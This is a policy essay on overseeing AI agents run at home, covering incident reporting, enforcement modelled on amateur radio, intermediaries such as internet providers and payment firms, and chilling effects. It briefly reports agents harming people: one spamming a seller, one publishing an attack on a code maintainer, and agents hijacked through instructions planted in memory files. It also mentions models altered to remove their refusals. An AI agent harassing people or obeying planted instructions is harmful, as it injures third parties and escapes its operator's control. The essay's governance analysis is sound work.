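| How can an analyst reach you? (The service deletes this after any follow-up.) | An email address |
| When did the problem start, and when did you notice it and stop the agent? | Saturday 9 pm; noticed Sunday noon; stopped ten minutes later |
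| What had you asked the agent to do? | Write to sellers about camera parts under $40 |
| What did it do? | Sent one seller the same question 30 times |
| Who was affected: you, someone else, or nobody this time? | One seller |
| What ended it? | The seller complained; no setting caught it |
| Which model was it, where did it run, and had anyone removed its refusals? | Qwen3.6-27B, on my own computer; no |
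| Which harness and skills did it use? | OpenClaw 2.0 and a marketplace skill |
| What could it do without approval, and when had you last checked it? | Send messages and buy parts under $40; Saturday 6 pm |
| Did text from an outsider tell it to do this? | No, it misunderstood the seller's reply |
| How many hours did it run in the past 30 days? | About 700 |
| What have you changed, and have you told the person affected? | Limited it to two messages per seller; apologised on Sunday |

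Reporters enter what ended the problem, so that the service can learn which safeguards work as well as which fail. The form has no field for the seller's name, because an analyst doesn't need it to understand the fault.

Helen should also attach the relevant part of the agent's log. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends collecting activity logs and details of an agent's tools, since a description of the outcome may not reveal the cause. The harness could fill in the technical answers and remove passwords and strangers' names. Helen herself should describe what she wanted and what happened, partly because a service that lets agents file reports without their owners could soon receive more than its staff can read.

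One report like this may lead only to a note in a newsletter. If 15 operators using the same skill described repeated messages, the service could alert the skill's author and OpenClaw's maintainers, who could add a limit for everyone.

### Why a rise in reports may be good news

The number of reports equals the number of incidents multiplied by the share that people report. Suppose agents run at home cause 10,000 incidents a year, and operators report 2% of them until a new safe harbour raises the share to 10%.

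| | Before | After, with the same harm | After, with half the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual incidents | 10,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Share reported | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| Reports | 200 | 1,000 | 500 |

Reports rise fivefold if harm stays the same, and more than double even if harm falls by half. A newspaper could easily describe either result as a surge in rogue agents.

In aviation, by contrast, monthly reports to a separate programme run by ACSF, a safety foundation for charter operators, fell 30%, from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. The foundation suggests that winter weather, better training and improved compliance may explain the fall, but acknowledges that people may have become less likely to report incidents. If the number of incidents had stayed the same, a fall from 50% to 35% in the share reported would have produced almost exactly this decline.

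Reports can also misrepresent which problems are common, because people are probably more willing to admit that someone attacked them than that they were careless. Suppose 9,000 of the 10,000 incidents come from operators' carelessness and 1,000 from outsiders taking over an agent. If people report 1% of the careless incidents and 10% of the takeovers, the service receives 90 reports of carelessness and 100 of takeover. Takeovers then make up more than half the reports but only a tenth of the incidents. A government that relied on these figures would spend too much on security and too little on safer defaults.

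Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to treat incident counts as safety rates without knowing how much people use a system. The running-hours question on Helen's form would help a little, but only people who report an incident fill it in. Surveying a random sample of operators, including those with nothing to report, would be better.

Comparing two lists of incidents can give a rough estimate of the total. If the service has 200 reports, websites have 150 complaints from the same period, and six incidents appear on both lists, the estimate is 200 × 150 ÷ 6, or 5,000. This assumes that being on one list does not affect an incident's chance of being on the other. But a complaint may prompt the operator to file a report, which would make the estimate too low. Matching the lists also requires some identifying detail, so the service would have to do it before deleting that information.

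### Whether to require reports

Mandatory reporting can bring in incidents that people would prefer to hide, and it works best when the authority knows who must report, as it does with licensed laboratories and large AI companies. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act*, for example, would require reports from certain model developers. Nobody has a list of people who run agents at home, so a general duty on them would be hard to enforce. It could also discourage late reports, because an operator who reported after the deadline would also be admitting the offence of missing it.

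Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes a proposal that would require companies to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons materials, while keeping reports of near misses and operational failures voluntary. For home operators, a narrower duty seems fair: someone who knows that their agent has seriously harmed a person should have to tell that person. Drivers already have to stop and identify themselves after a collision, and the US Supreme Court upheld such a law in 1971 against the objection that it forced people to incriminate themselves. All other reporting by home operators should probably be voluntary.

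*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, treats the enforcement of reporting and the anonymity of reporters as separate design choices. The designers of a voluntary system for agents would still have to decide what to protect reporters from. The FAA can encourage pilots to report by protecting their licences, which it controls. Most people who run agents have no licence to lose and worry more about lawsuits or prosecution. Congress could bar the use of a report as evidence against the person who filed it, while leaving victims free to prove their case from other records. It has already given similar protection to some reports about errors in medical care. Deleting reporters' names would also help, because the reporting service could not then be made to disclose them.

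The rule on crimes would need to be narrower than in aviation. If an agent logs in with a password it found, the report will describe what looks like hacking, even if the operator didn't intend it. A service that sent every such report to prosecutors would discourage the people with the most useful information from reporting. It should refer only reports that suggest the operator meant to break in.

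A safe harbour could excuse negligence, since an operator could ignore an agent all week, then file a form and escape punishment. Even a careless violation can count as inadvertent under the FAA's rules. But victims could still claim compensation, and the protection might apply only to operators who stopped the agent on the day they learned of the harm, told the person affected where possible, filed within three days and had not used the protection in the past two years. As in aviation, the filing deadline should run from when operators should have noticed the harm, so that they can't delay it by not reading the log.

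These conditions would separate the two best-documented cases of 2026 fairly well. Andrew tried to restore the stranger's booking and had the flaw reported to the supplier, so he could probably have qualified by stopping the agent and filing promptly. Rathbun's operator knew that the agent had caused anger and left it running for days. The duty to stop the agent would have ruled that operator out, though aviation's ten-day deadline alone would not have.

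## Finding operators and making rules stick

Licences, identifiers and reporting duties have little effect on people who ignore them unless someone can find those people. Amateur radio has an unusually complete system for finding them, and volunteers do much of the work.

### From a complaint to a fine

A typical US amateur radio case can go through five stages.

1. A listener notes the frequency, time and call sign of a station that seems to be breaking the rules, and emails the details to the Volunteer Monitor programme.
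2. A trained volunteer listens for the station and collects evidence.
3. The programme contacts the operator, usually through an advisory notice, which has no legal force.
4. If that fails, or the breach is flagrant, the programme refers the case to the FCC, which can send an official warning.
5. The FCC proposes a fine, considers the operator's reply and then orders payment. It can also try to revoke the licence.

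The FCC proposed the programme after closing several regional offices and cutting its field staff. Under a formal agreement, ARRL trains and vets the monitors, and the FCC gives priority to the cases they develop. ARRL caps the number of monitors at 250, keeps their names from the public and accredits them for up to three years at a time.

The Volunteer Monitor programme began in 2020. According to ARRL's *New Volunteer Monitor Program is Up and Running*, 165 monitors logged about 4,300 hours that March. The programme had 30 open cases, five of them commending good operators, and had not yet referred any of the others to the FCC. Only one case lacked a suspect. The people who answered calls and emails from the programme's coordinator, Riley Hollingsworth, had either stopped or explained themselves.

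Volunteer monitors listened for roughly 400 hours per advisory notice in January and February 2021. ARRL's *January 2021 Volunteer Monitor Program Report* (2021) lists 11 notices and 4,439 hours, and its *February 2021 Volunteer Monitor Program Report* (2021) lists 10 notices and 3,920 hours. Occasionally, a single event produces many notices. After a contest that March, 21 operators in 14 states received advisories because their signals had strayed past the edge of a band, according to ARRL's *April 2021 Volunteer Monitor Program Report Released* (2021).

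Few cases go further than a notice. ARRL's *November 2021 Volunteer Monitor Program Report* (2021) describes 11 notices and one referral to the FCC, which also passed two cases to the volunteers. Most of the notices concerned technical faults or people using frequencies above their licence class. One operator in Los Angeles learned that the programme had asked the FCC not to renew their licence until the operator resolved the case. When a licence is about to expire, the authorities can put pressure on its holder in this way without imposing a fine.

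These figures suggest that a polite message from someone knowledgeable is often enough to correct a mistake. But they come from the programme itself and do not show how many violations go unnoticed. Some mistakes keep recurring across the hobby. AK9R, an amateur who described the July 2025 report on a mailing list, noted that beginners were still using frequencies their licence did not cover.

### A quick identification and a slow penalty

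A case from Idaho shows how long the later stages can take. On 17 and 18 July 2021, Jason Frawley, a licensed amateur radio operator, transmitted on a government frequency that firefighters were using to direct aircraft over a 1,000-acre wildfire. He warned them about hazards to a radio site and said he was at a nearby airstrip. On the second afternoon, the official running the fire operation left the scene, drove to the airstrip and told Frawley to stop.

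The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2025) fined Frawley $34,000, made up of $10,000 for each day of unauthorised operation and $7,000 for each day of interference. The FCC had proposed this amount in June 2022 and received Frawley's reply a month later, but did not release the order until January 2025. The penalty took almost three and a half years, even though finding the operator had taken about a day. The complaint came from the US Forest Service, so a shortage of volunteer monitors doesn't explain the delay.

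Frawley argued that the transmissions were a good-faith attempt to help. The FCC replied that a "willful" violation requires only that a person consciously did the act, whether or not they meant to break the law. A rule for agents could take the same approach and make it a violation to leave an agent unattended beyond a set limit. An authority could then prove a breach without showing what the operator wanted the agent to do.

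Even a fine as large as Frawley's does not have to be paid immediately. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), the US Supreme Court upheld the FCC's fining process in June 2026 in a case brought by phone companies. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders* (2026) adds that the duty to pay arises only after a new trial before a jury. If an individual refuses to pay, the government therefore has to decide whether the sum justifies a lawsuit. Fines of a few hundred dollars each on agent operators would rarely justify one.

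### How likely a penalty has to be

In a simple model of deterrence, people compare the cost of complying with the penalty they expect for not complying. A rule deters when *p* × *F* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the probability of being penalized, *F* is the size of the penalty and *C* is the cost of complying. If compliance costs an operator $100 in time and lost convenience, and the fine is $1,000, the probability of being fined must exceed 10% for the rule to deter.

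The table gives the fine at which someone would break even. Anything larger deters them.

| Probability of a penalty | Fine when compliance costs $100 | Fine when compliance costs $5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $200 | $10 |
| 10% | $1,000 | $50 |
| 1% | $10,000 | $500 |
| 0.1% | $100,000 | $5,000 |

The bottom row is close to the rate at which the FCC fined citizens' band licensees in 1974. Few legislators would support fining a hobbyist $100,000 for forgetting to renew a timer. The right-hand column is more promising. If the harness handles most of the compliance work by default, complying may cost only $5, and a modest fine can then deter people even when enforcement is rare.

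A small penalty can also deter breaches better than a large one if it is more likely to be imposed. If a website notices 60% of breaches and closes the account, which is worth $200 to its owner, the expected loss is $120, more than the $100 cost of complying. A $1,000 fine that reaches 1% of violators has an expected cost of only $10.

The model is limited because people act on the risk they perceive, which may be very different from the real one, and many follow rules because they think the rules are fair. A careless operator may never weigh the risk. In a 2013 review of research on crime, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the certainty of getting caught deters people much more than the severity of the punishment.

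### Could anyone have found MJ Rathbun's operator?

The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh is a good test of whether operators can be found, because its conduct was so visible. Its operator made contact only by choice and remained anonymous. Although the agent was almost certain to be detected, there was almost no chance of identifying the person responsible without legal help.

A lawsuit might have changed that. In the United States, a claimant can sue an unknown defendant and ask the court to order a platform to hand over the account's email address and connection records. Courts usually check first that the claim has some substance, because the Constitution protects anonymous speech. The records might lead to a home internet provider, a server company or a privacy service that keeps no logs. Some internet providers share one public address among many customers, so the claimant may also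 need the exact time and connection details. Each company may delete its records before the next court order arrives.

The overall probability of a penalty is the product of several smaller ones. Suppose that:

- half of all victims realise an agent was responsible;
- a tenth of those pursue it;
- 40% of those who pursue it learn the operator's name;
- half of those obtain a penalty that the operator actually pays.

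The result is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 1%. The inputs are guesses, but for a minor harm by a single agent, it is hard to choose plausible numbers that reach the 10% in the earlier example. A serious crime is different because the police have stronger powers and more reason to use them.

Radio is easier to police than AI agents because investigators can trace a signal to its transmitter. In July 2025, FCC agents used direction-finding equipment to trace interference on an ambulance dispatch channel to the home of David Kundston, a licensed amateur, according to This Week in Amateur Radio (2026). Kundston's handheld radio was set to monitor the channel, and its "audio relay" feature was on. An agent operator could be negligent in much the same way, by switching on a feature without understanding its effect on others. But direction-finding equipment can't locate an agent. A website can record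 the internet address an agent uses, but usually only the internet provider can match that address to a household.

### Businesses that stand between an agent and the world

Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, separate two problems in governing decentralized AI. An "accountability gap" exists when nobody can identify a responsible person, and an "incapacitation gap" exists when the responsible person cannot change or stop the system. An agent on a home computer usually has only the accountability gap, because its owner can switch it off. Hu and Rong argue for building limits into the systems that agents use, since rules addressed to people fail when nobody can find those people. For an agent run at home, those limits have to be outside the operator's computer, so they depend on intermediaries, the businesses that connect the operator to the outside world.

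The FCC already enforces the ban on pirate radio partly through intermediaries. A 2020 law lets it fine property owners who knowingly allow pirate broadcasts from their buildings. In the 2025 fiscal year, it sent 28 notices to owners or managers, according to In Compliance Magazine, and issued six final fining orders against pirate broadcasters. A landlord can inspect the roof for an antenna, but the businesses that serve an agent's operator see less, and each sees something different.

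### Internet providers and the Mirai experiment

Internet providers are poorly placed to find agents in general, although they know who pays for each connection and can restrict or suspend it. A provider can see how much data a household sends and usually which services it contacts, but encryption hides most of the content. When the model runs locally, its calculations produce no internet traffic. Hu and Rong give the example of a Mac mini running a compressed model with 27 billion parameters, which no scheme that monitors large data centres would detect. The agent's visits to websites look much like browsing, and its regular wake-ups look like those of a phone or thermostat.

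Internet providers are better placed to act when someone else has identified a dangerous machine. The closest evidence comes from Mirai, malicious software that took over home cameras, routers and video recorders and used them to attack other systems. In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (2019), Çetin and colleagues worked with a medium-sized internet provider to study 220 customers with infected devices, combining observation with a randomised trial. The provider put some customers in a "walled garden", a quarantine that blocked most of the internet and showed a page explaining how to fix the problem. It sent others only an email and gave a control group no notice.

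With quarantine, 92% of infections were cleaned up within 14 days. Email had no observable effect compared with the control group. But 58% to 74% of infections also disappeared in the control group and two other networks where nobody told the customers, so quarantine added roughly 18 to 34 percentage points. That is still a large improvement, because it left 8% of devices infected instead of 26% to 42%.

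The customers did not need to understand the problem to fix it. Some ran antivirus software on a computer when the infected device was a camera. Restarting a device removes Mirai from its memory, so a confused customer could succeed by unplugging devices and plugging them back in. Only 5% of the customers who had cleaned up were reinfected in the next five months.

Two later studies by overlapping teams qualify this result. In 2021, Rodríguez and colleagues randomly assigned 177 customers with Mirai-type infections to quarantine, email or a control group. Only 24% of customers who received a notice completed all five recommended steps, although 92% completed at least one. In 2022, Rodríguez and colleagues compared 760 customers with different kinds of malware. QSnatch, which infects home storage devices and survives a restart, had a 30% chance of remaining after 180 days.

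A hijacked agent is probably more like QSnatch, because OpenClaw keeps its memory and skills in files on disk. If an attacker plants an instruction there, restarting the computer will not remove it. An operator would need to be told specific steps, such as restoring an earlier copy of the memory and replacing every password the agent held.

Mirai was also easy to find because infected devices constantly searched the internet for new victims. A hijacked agent may do nothing as noticeable. The method is better suited to exposed control pages and open model servers, since security companies already find these by scanning and could tell the provider which address to contact. The email result suggests that a warning without any interruption would achieve little, so the provider could begin by blocking incoming connections to the exposed program, which would leave the rest of the household online.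 Full quarantine should come later, because a family may depend on the connection for work, phone calls or a medical alarm.

### Websites and code platforms

A website's administrators can see what an agent does there, so they are the intermediaries best placed to address most of the harm documented in 2026. They can slow an account down, remove a post or close the account within minutes, wherever the agent's operator lives. They can also prevent some harms without identifying anyone, as a simple ownership check would have done at the gym.

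Code platforms can go further because they set terms for automated accounts. GitHub allows a "machine account" if a human sets it up, provides a valid email address and accepts responsibility for its actions. This rule does not fully resolve the Rathbun case, because a valid email address may not reveal the operator's name. GitHub could require an operator to answer a complaint within two days and suspend the account if they did not. That would have given Shambaugh a way to reach the operator, or at least to stop the agent's activity on GitHub, without a court order.

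Suspensions have limited reach because each site controls only its own accounts. The agent published its attack on a separate website, so suspending its GitHub account would have removed the link in the matplotlib discussion but left the post online. An operator can also open a new account, although they lose more if the old one had a reputation, contacts or special access.

### Repositories, rented servers and payment firms

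The host of a model repository can see which files people publish and roughly how often others download them. The host can ask for a name before a download, remove a model or attach a warning, but cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Hu and Rong observe that altered versions appear within days of a release. Removing versions that someone has altered to remove their refusals might inconvenience a casual user, but it would also affect legitimate users, and a determined person would find another copy.

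Repositories have more control over skills and updates, because operators come back for new ones. Removing a malicious skill from ClawHub protects everyone who has not yet installed it, and a warning inside the harness could reach many operators who already have it.

Companies that rent out servers have stronger powers, because they receive abuse complaints and can disconnect a machine without entering anyone's home. Many exposed OpenClaw installations seem to be on rented servers, so these companies could probably fix a large share of them by restricting access until the customer responds. According to Qu and colleagues, even if an agent earns its own money, others can still stop it through its host or through accounts tied to a verified identity. However, some of these companies accept cryptocurrency, and a customer under pressure can move the agent elsewhere.

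Payment firms usually know their customers best, because the law requires them to check identities. They can see the amount, time and recipient of a purchase, and can refuse it, limit it or freeze the account. This makes them useful against fraud, runaway spending and anyone who pays for many servers or accounts. They could not have done anything about the Rathbun attack or the gym booking, which involved no suspicious payment. Cryptocurrency also weakens this control. Qu and colleagues note that nobody can disable a cryptographic wallet at the level of the underlying network, although an exchange can refuse to convert its contents into ordinary money.

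### Why DNA suppliers make a better gate

In biology, companies that manufacture DNA have more control than any of these intermediaries, because a person who wants a particular gene usually orders it from one of them. Suppliers that screen orders compare the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. If something looks wrong, a specialist reviews the order before it ships. Many suppliers also refuse to deliver to home addresses, which is one reason amateurs join community labs.

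Members of the main industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, have voluntarily screened orders since 2009. The group estimates that its members represent about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. A 2024 US framework required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, but the White House ordered a revision the following year.

In a 2024 test of supplier screening, Edison, Toner and Esvelt ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, using simple methods to disguise them, and 36 suppliers shipped the fragments. The result shows that a supplier can meet a screening standard on paper and still miss someone who is trying to evade it. It does not show that the 36 suppliers would have supplied a working virus, which takes considerable skill to assemble.

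DNA screening works as well as it does because a customer needs a new order for each new sequence, which gives the supplier repeated chances to refuse. The supplier can also check the dangerous sequence itself. A person downloads a model once and can use it for anything from sorting photographs to fraud, so whoever hosts the model has one chance to judge a use the person may not have decided on yet. Screening hardware purchases would be no better, because a graphics card bought for an agent is identical to one bought for games.

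Biology may be moving in the same direction. Benchtop machines let a laboratory make short pieces of DNA without sending the sequence to a supplier. However, manufacturers can build screening into these machines and keep them connected to updated lists, and the machines still need chemical supplies, whereas a local model needs only electricity. The remaining check on agents comes when they need an email account, a payment or a large rented server. The intermediary can refuse a particular action, though it cannot prevent someone from running the model.

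### Operators abroad and people who keep coming back

A national regulator has little power over an operator in another country. It can ask that country's authorities for help, but this is slow, and they may refuse if the conduct is not a crime there. But a website can block a foreign account as quickly as a domestic one. Action by websites and other intermediaries is therefore often the only practical remedy for small cross-border harms.

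Stopping the person also doesn't always stop the system. Hu and Rong cite Tornado Cash, a service that hides the source of cryptocurrency. A Dutch court sentenced its co-founder Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison, but the software kept running on a public blockchain. The same applies to agents that their operators have deliberately put beyond their own control. An ordinary agent on a home computer stops when the police take the computer, unless the owner has left a copy running elsewhere.

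Some people keep breaking the rules even when the authorities know who they are. According to Amateur Radio Newsline's *Unlicensed Radio Operator Gets Newest Warning from FCC*, Jack Gerritsen obtained an amateur licence in 2001, but the FCC revoked it within days because of an earlier conviction for interfering with public safety radio. Gerritsen stayed on the air and received a $21,000 fine and later a seven-year prison sentence. Twenty years after that sentence, the FCC's *Notice of Unlicensed Operation* (2026) records that in early March its agents again traced illegal transmissions to Gerritsen's home, where the operator announced that "Jack is back". The FCC sent the warning on 28 May.

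Gerritsen made no effort to hide, but someone who misuses agents deliberately can use stolen accounts and route traffic through other people's home connections, and probably won't take advisory notices seriously. Intermediaries can make misuse slower and more expensive, for example by limiting new accounts. Catching the offender takes an ordinary criminal investigation, which often succeeds because the offender spends the proceeds, boasts or reuses an old email address.

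### Blocking the wrong person

Intermediaries act quickly partly because they do not have to prove anything to a court, and this makes mistakes likely. Suppose an internet provider has one million household customers, of whom 1,000 have an agent that is harming others. The provider buys a detector that catches 90% of these households and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The detector will flag 900 households correctly and 9,990 wrongly. If the provider cuts off every flagged household, more than nine in ten of those cut off will have done nothing wrong.

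Intermediaries should respond to evidence of a specific problem, such as an exposed control page that a second scan confirms or a complaint with a record of the messages, rather than try to block every connection that looks like an agent. They should also check complaints, because anyone who dislikes an operator could send several false ones. ARRL asks people who report a radio violation for their name and call sign, which discourages false reports, and has a trained monitor examine the evidence.

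The person affected needs to know what happened and have a quick way to challenge it. Frawley had a month to answer the proposed fine and could contest it before a jury, whereas someone who loses an email account may get only an automated message. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires hosting services to give reasons when they restrict an account, and most larger platforms must also offer a way to complain. For agents, an intermediary could first restrict only the harmful function, such as sending messages, while a person reviews the case. A day of blocked messages is much easier to put right than the loss of ten years of email.

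### Matching the remedy to the harm

The best remedies for neglect are direct contact and limits set by the websites where agents act. The radio programme's experience suggests that many careless people will correct a mistake if someone can reach them and explain it. A site that requires confirmation before an irreversible action also protects strangers from operators who never read the message. Fines are a poor remedy for most neglect because they would be rare and late.

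When an attacker takes over an agent, the best approach is to find the exposed machine and restrict its connection until the owner repairs it. Internet providers and server companies can do this, and the Mirai trial is fairly good evidence that it gets machines repaired when emailing the owner does not. This approach will work less well if the attacker reached the agent through a malicious email, since a scan would not find it. Punishing an owner who is also a victim makes little sense unless they have ignored repeated warnings.

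Deliberate misuse calls for criminal investigation, while payment firms and platforms limit the damage. Large penalties may deter some people if the police pursue enough cases to make the threat credible. Advisory notices and checks at model repositories will do very little, because offenders can ignore the notices and may already have the weights.

A fine cannot influence an owner who has forgotten that an agent exists, and an email may reach only an inbox that the agent itself reads. Abandoned agents therefore need controls that work without the owner's response. Websites and email providers could make an agent's access expire every 30 days unless the owner signs in again, which would eventually stop a forgotten agent from using those accounts even if its computer kept running. Server companies could suspend a machine whose owner ignores a security warning.

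## What oversight would deter, and whom

Rules aimed at careless or malicious operators also affect people whose agents harm nobody. These people are probably the large majority, and a local agent can matter a great deal to them. It can sort medical letters without giving a company a copy. Someone who can't easily use a keyboard or read a screen may be able to have an agent fill in forms instead of asking a relative. A student can alter an open-weight model and study the result, which hosted services allow only within limits, and researchers without a university post can study how agents fail. Anyone who has the weights can keep their agent when a supplier raises prices, retires a model or closes an account.

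A chilling effect occurs when a rule, or fear of one, leads people to give up lawful activity. It could come from the money and time needed to comply, from having to reveal one's identity, from fear of prosecution, or from uncertainty about the law. The evidence on all four comes from activities other than running agents.

### Money and time: two changes to the radio licence

The US government removed one burden from amateur radio in 2007 and added another in 2022. The FCC's *Amateur Service Rules* (2007) ended the Morse code exam for the General and Extra licences on 23 February. The entry-level Technician licence had been available without Morse since 1991, according to *What?*, a post on AmateurRadio.com.

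New amateur radio licences rose by 84%, from 16,368 in 2005 to 30,144 in 2009, according to ARRL's *2009 Sees Surge of New Amateur Radio Licensees*. The growth lasted, and ARRL's *Another Outstanding Year for Amateur Radio Licensing* (2017) reported a net gain of nearly 87,000 licensees over the decade, after several years of decline.

The Morse exam had probably put people off, but these figures overstate its effect. The comparison starts in 2005, when numbers were already falling. Most newcomers start as Technicians, who already did not need Morse, so dropping the exam could attract them only by making it easier to advance later. Some people also needed a licence for work. Howell, in *The Decline in ARRL Membership and Market Share, 2001-2023*, recalls teaching licence classes for a state hospital association.

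The $35 fee for new licences and renewals began on 19 April 2022, according to ARRL's *New Amateur Radio License Applications Fee To Become Effective April 19, 2022* (2022). The FCC had proposed $50 but accepted that this was too high given how little staff time was involved (ARRL's *FCC Reduces Proposed Amateur Radio Application Fee to $35*, 2020). The table compares ARRL figures from before the fee with those from four years after it began.

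| Licence class | End of 2018 | April 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technician | 384,145 | 361,436 | −22,709 |
| General | 175,949 | 184,911 | +8,962 |
| Amateur Extra | 147,369 | 157,889 | +10,520 |
| Advanced and Novice, which the FCC no longer issues | 47,967 | 31,068 | −16,899 |
| Total | 755,430 | 735,304 | −20,126 |

The total fell by 2.7%, but the two discontinued classes account for more than four-fifths of the net loss. Without them, the total fell by 3,227, or less than 0.5%. The two counts come from different compilers, so a difference that small means little.

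The fall is larger when measured from the peak, at nearly 30,000 according to Howell, who also notes a similar fall around 2004, long before the fee. Greiner (2024), in *U. S. Amateur Radio Data*, found that most of the losses between December 2021 and June 2024 were among Technicians, who seemed to be letting their licences expire. The fee may have prompted some of them to leave. Howell suggests other reasons: federal emergency grants that had encouraged people to get licences had largely ended, and hospitals had moved to satellite phones.

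Amateur radio has also declined in Japan. ICQ Podcast's *Number of Amateur Radio Operators in Japan Continues Declining* (2026) reported that the number of stations there fell 24% in ten years, from 435,969 to 332,120. Japan's population is also shrinking, as the podcast mentions, but a loss of 3 million people in five years is far too small to explain the drop in stations.

The fee therefore seems to have had a small effect so far. The effect may still grow, because licences last ten years and only about 40% of holders will have reached a renewal date since the fee began. A $35 fee for a two-year agent licence would also cost five times as much per year as the same fee for a ten-year licence.

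Counts of amateur radio licences are an imperfect guide to what licensing would deter among people who run agents. An amateur who gives up the licence usually loses the hobby too, but someone put off by an agent licence could run the agent without one. A low number of agent licences might therefore reflect widespread disobedience rather than a loss of useful activity.

### Exposure: Wikipedia after the surveillance disclosures

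In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden about US surveillance of the internet. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) tested whether people then avoided reading about terrorism. Penney matched 48 terrorism-related terms from a Department of Homeland Security list to English Wikipedia articles and added up the articles' monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014. The articles, on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks, received 81 million views in those 32 months.

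Average monthly views fell about 19%, from 2,775,709 before the disclosures to 2,249,095 afterwards. An average can't separate a sudden change from a gradual one, so Penney fitted one trend line to the months before June 2013 and another to the months after. The gap between the lines showed an immediate drop of more than 30%. Without the article on Hamas, whose views spiked during two wars in Gaza, the drop was just under 25%, and the trend went from rising to falling.

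Views of English Wikipedia as a whole fell by 15% in the same month. Subtracting this leaves a drop of about ten percentage points that might be due to fear of surveillance. Penney also describes studies by Marthews and Tucker, who found a 5% fall in Google searches for sensitive terms, and by Preibusch, who found that changes in privacy behaviour "faded quickly".

Penney also asked 415 people how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring them. On a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), the average was 2.62. Penney considers this noteworthy because it was higher than for the other questions, but it is still slightly below the scale's midpoint.

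The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) praised Penney's care with the statistics but noted that the article data covered only desktop computers, at a time when readers were moving to phones. According to *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019), mobile views grew from about 12% to 32% of the total over the period. That shift alone would cut desktop views by about 23% if total readership stayed the same. It could explain much of the later decline, but not a sudden drop in one month.

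In a lawsuit over surveillance, Salzberg, a statistician, worked for the US Justice Department, and Penney gave evidence for Wikipedia's owner. Salzberg argued that views had peaked in April 2013, the month of the Boston Marathon bombing, and were already falling in May, before the disclosures. Salzberg also found no lasting decline in data running to 2018, after adjusting the earlier figures for mobile use. Penney replied with tests in which a break in June fitted the data better than one in the neighbouring months.

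Salzberg was defending a client, but the points about April and mobile use are strong. A modest, temporary effect seems plausible, but the evidence for a permanent one is weak.

The study is most relevant to rules that would require a record of what an agent reads. Wikipedia's readers were doing something lawful and private, much like an owner whose agent looks up an illness. The study is less relevant to identifiers for agents that post or buy things, because the owner already expects other people to see those actions. An identifier that hides the owner's name should also cause less fear, provided people trust whoever can reveal the name.

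### Fear of prosecution: the Kurtz case

Steve Kurtz taught art at the University at Buffalo and helped found Critical Art Ensemble, a group that made works about biotechnology. In May 2004 his wife, Hope, died of heart failure at home, and he called emergency services. The responders noticed his laboratory equipment and bacterial cultures, and the authorities called in the FBI. Agents detained Kurtz, searched the house in protective suits and took his computers, manuscripts and equipment. Health officials found nothing dangerous.

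Prosecutors first investigated Kurtz under the law on biological weapons. A grand jury instead indicted him and Robert Ferrell, a geneticist at the University of Pittsburgh, for mail and wire fraud. The charges concerned $256 worth of harmless bacteria that Ferrell had obtained for Kurtz, and carried a maximum sentence of 20 years. Ferrell, who was seriously ill, pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and received a $500 fine. In April 2008 a judge dismissed the case against Kurtz because the allegations in the indictment, even if true, did not amount to a crime.

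Nobody seems to have measured how many artists or amateurs gave up biology because of the prosecution, but the DIY biology movement as a whole kept growing. *DIY Bio* (Ikemoto, 2017) dates the movement's formative events to the years during and just after the case: a 2005 Wired article about setting up a home lab, the launch of DIYbio.org in 2008 and the opening of the community lab Genspace in 2010. The FBI's later outreach to amateurs may have helped the movement grow.

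The case may still have deterred some people despite this growth. Ikemoto notes that key people in those events worked in synthetic biology labs or came from a student competition in the field, so they had credentials and colleagues who could vouch for them. An artist working alone had more reason to stop, and people who quietly abandon a project leave no record.

The case is worrying for someone who runs an agent because an investigation can do great damage even if it ends without a conviction. Kurtz spent four years under suspicion although the bacteria had harmed nobody. A model with its refusals removed could alarm an investigator who doesn't know the field as much as the petri dishes in Kurtz's house did. A law against possessing such a model would make people who run agents fear an investigation much more than a law against breaking into computers would.

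### Uncertainty about what is lawful

People who can't tell whether an activity is legal may also give it up, even if nobody has threatened them. The closest evidence comes from security researchers, who look for flaws in other people's software. In a 2016 survey that a US Commerce Department agency helped organise, 60% of the researchers cited the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a company to disclose a flaw. The respondents chose to take part, so they may not be representative, and saying they might not work with a company is weaker evidence than having stayed silent. The share is still high for people whose work helps others.

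The US Justice Department responded to such concerns in 2022 by telling prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. This probably reassured some researchers, but it did not stop companies from suing them.

Agent operators are similarly unsure about websites' bans on agents and about what a court would consider reckless. This uncertainty affects conscientious people most, because they are more likely to read the rules and worry about them.

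### What US law allows regulators to do

US regulators could not remove all these burdens by careful drafting, because the Constitution prohibits some rules altogether. In McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. In Watchtower v. Village of Stratton (2002), it struck down a rule requiring people to get a permit before going door to door to promote a cause, even though the permit was free. The Court objected partly because applicants had to give up their anonymity. It suggested that a permit limited to sales and fundraising would have been easier to defend.

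A duty to register before using an agent to publish opinions would closely resemble the Stratton permit. The agent itself probably has no right to free speech, but the person using it does. A registration duty only for agents that buy, sell or raise money would be easier to defend in court. Some identity checks are constitutional, since in 2025 the Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornography sites verify their visitors' ages.

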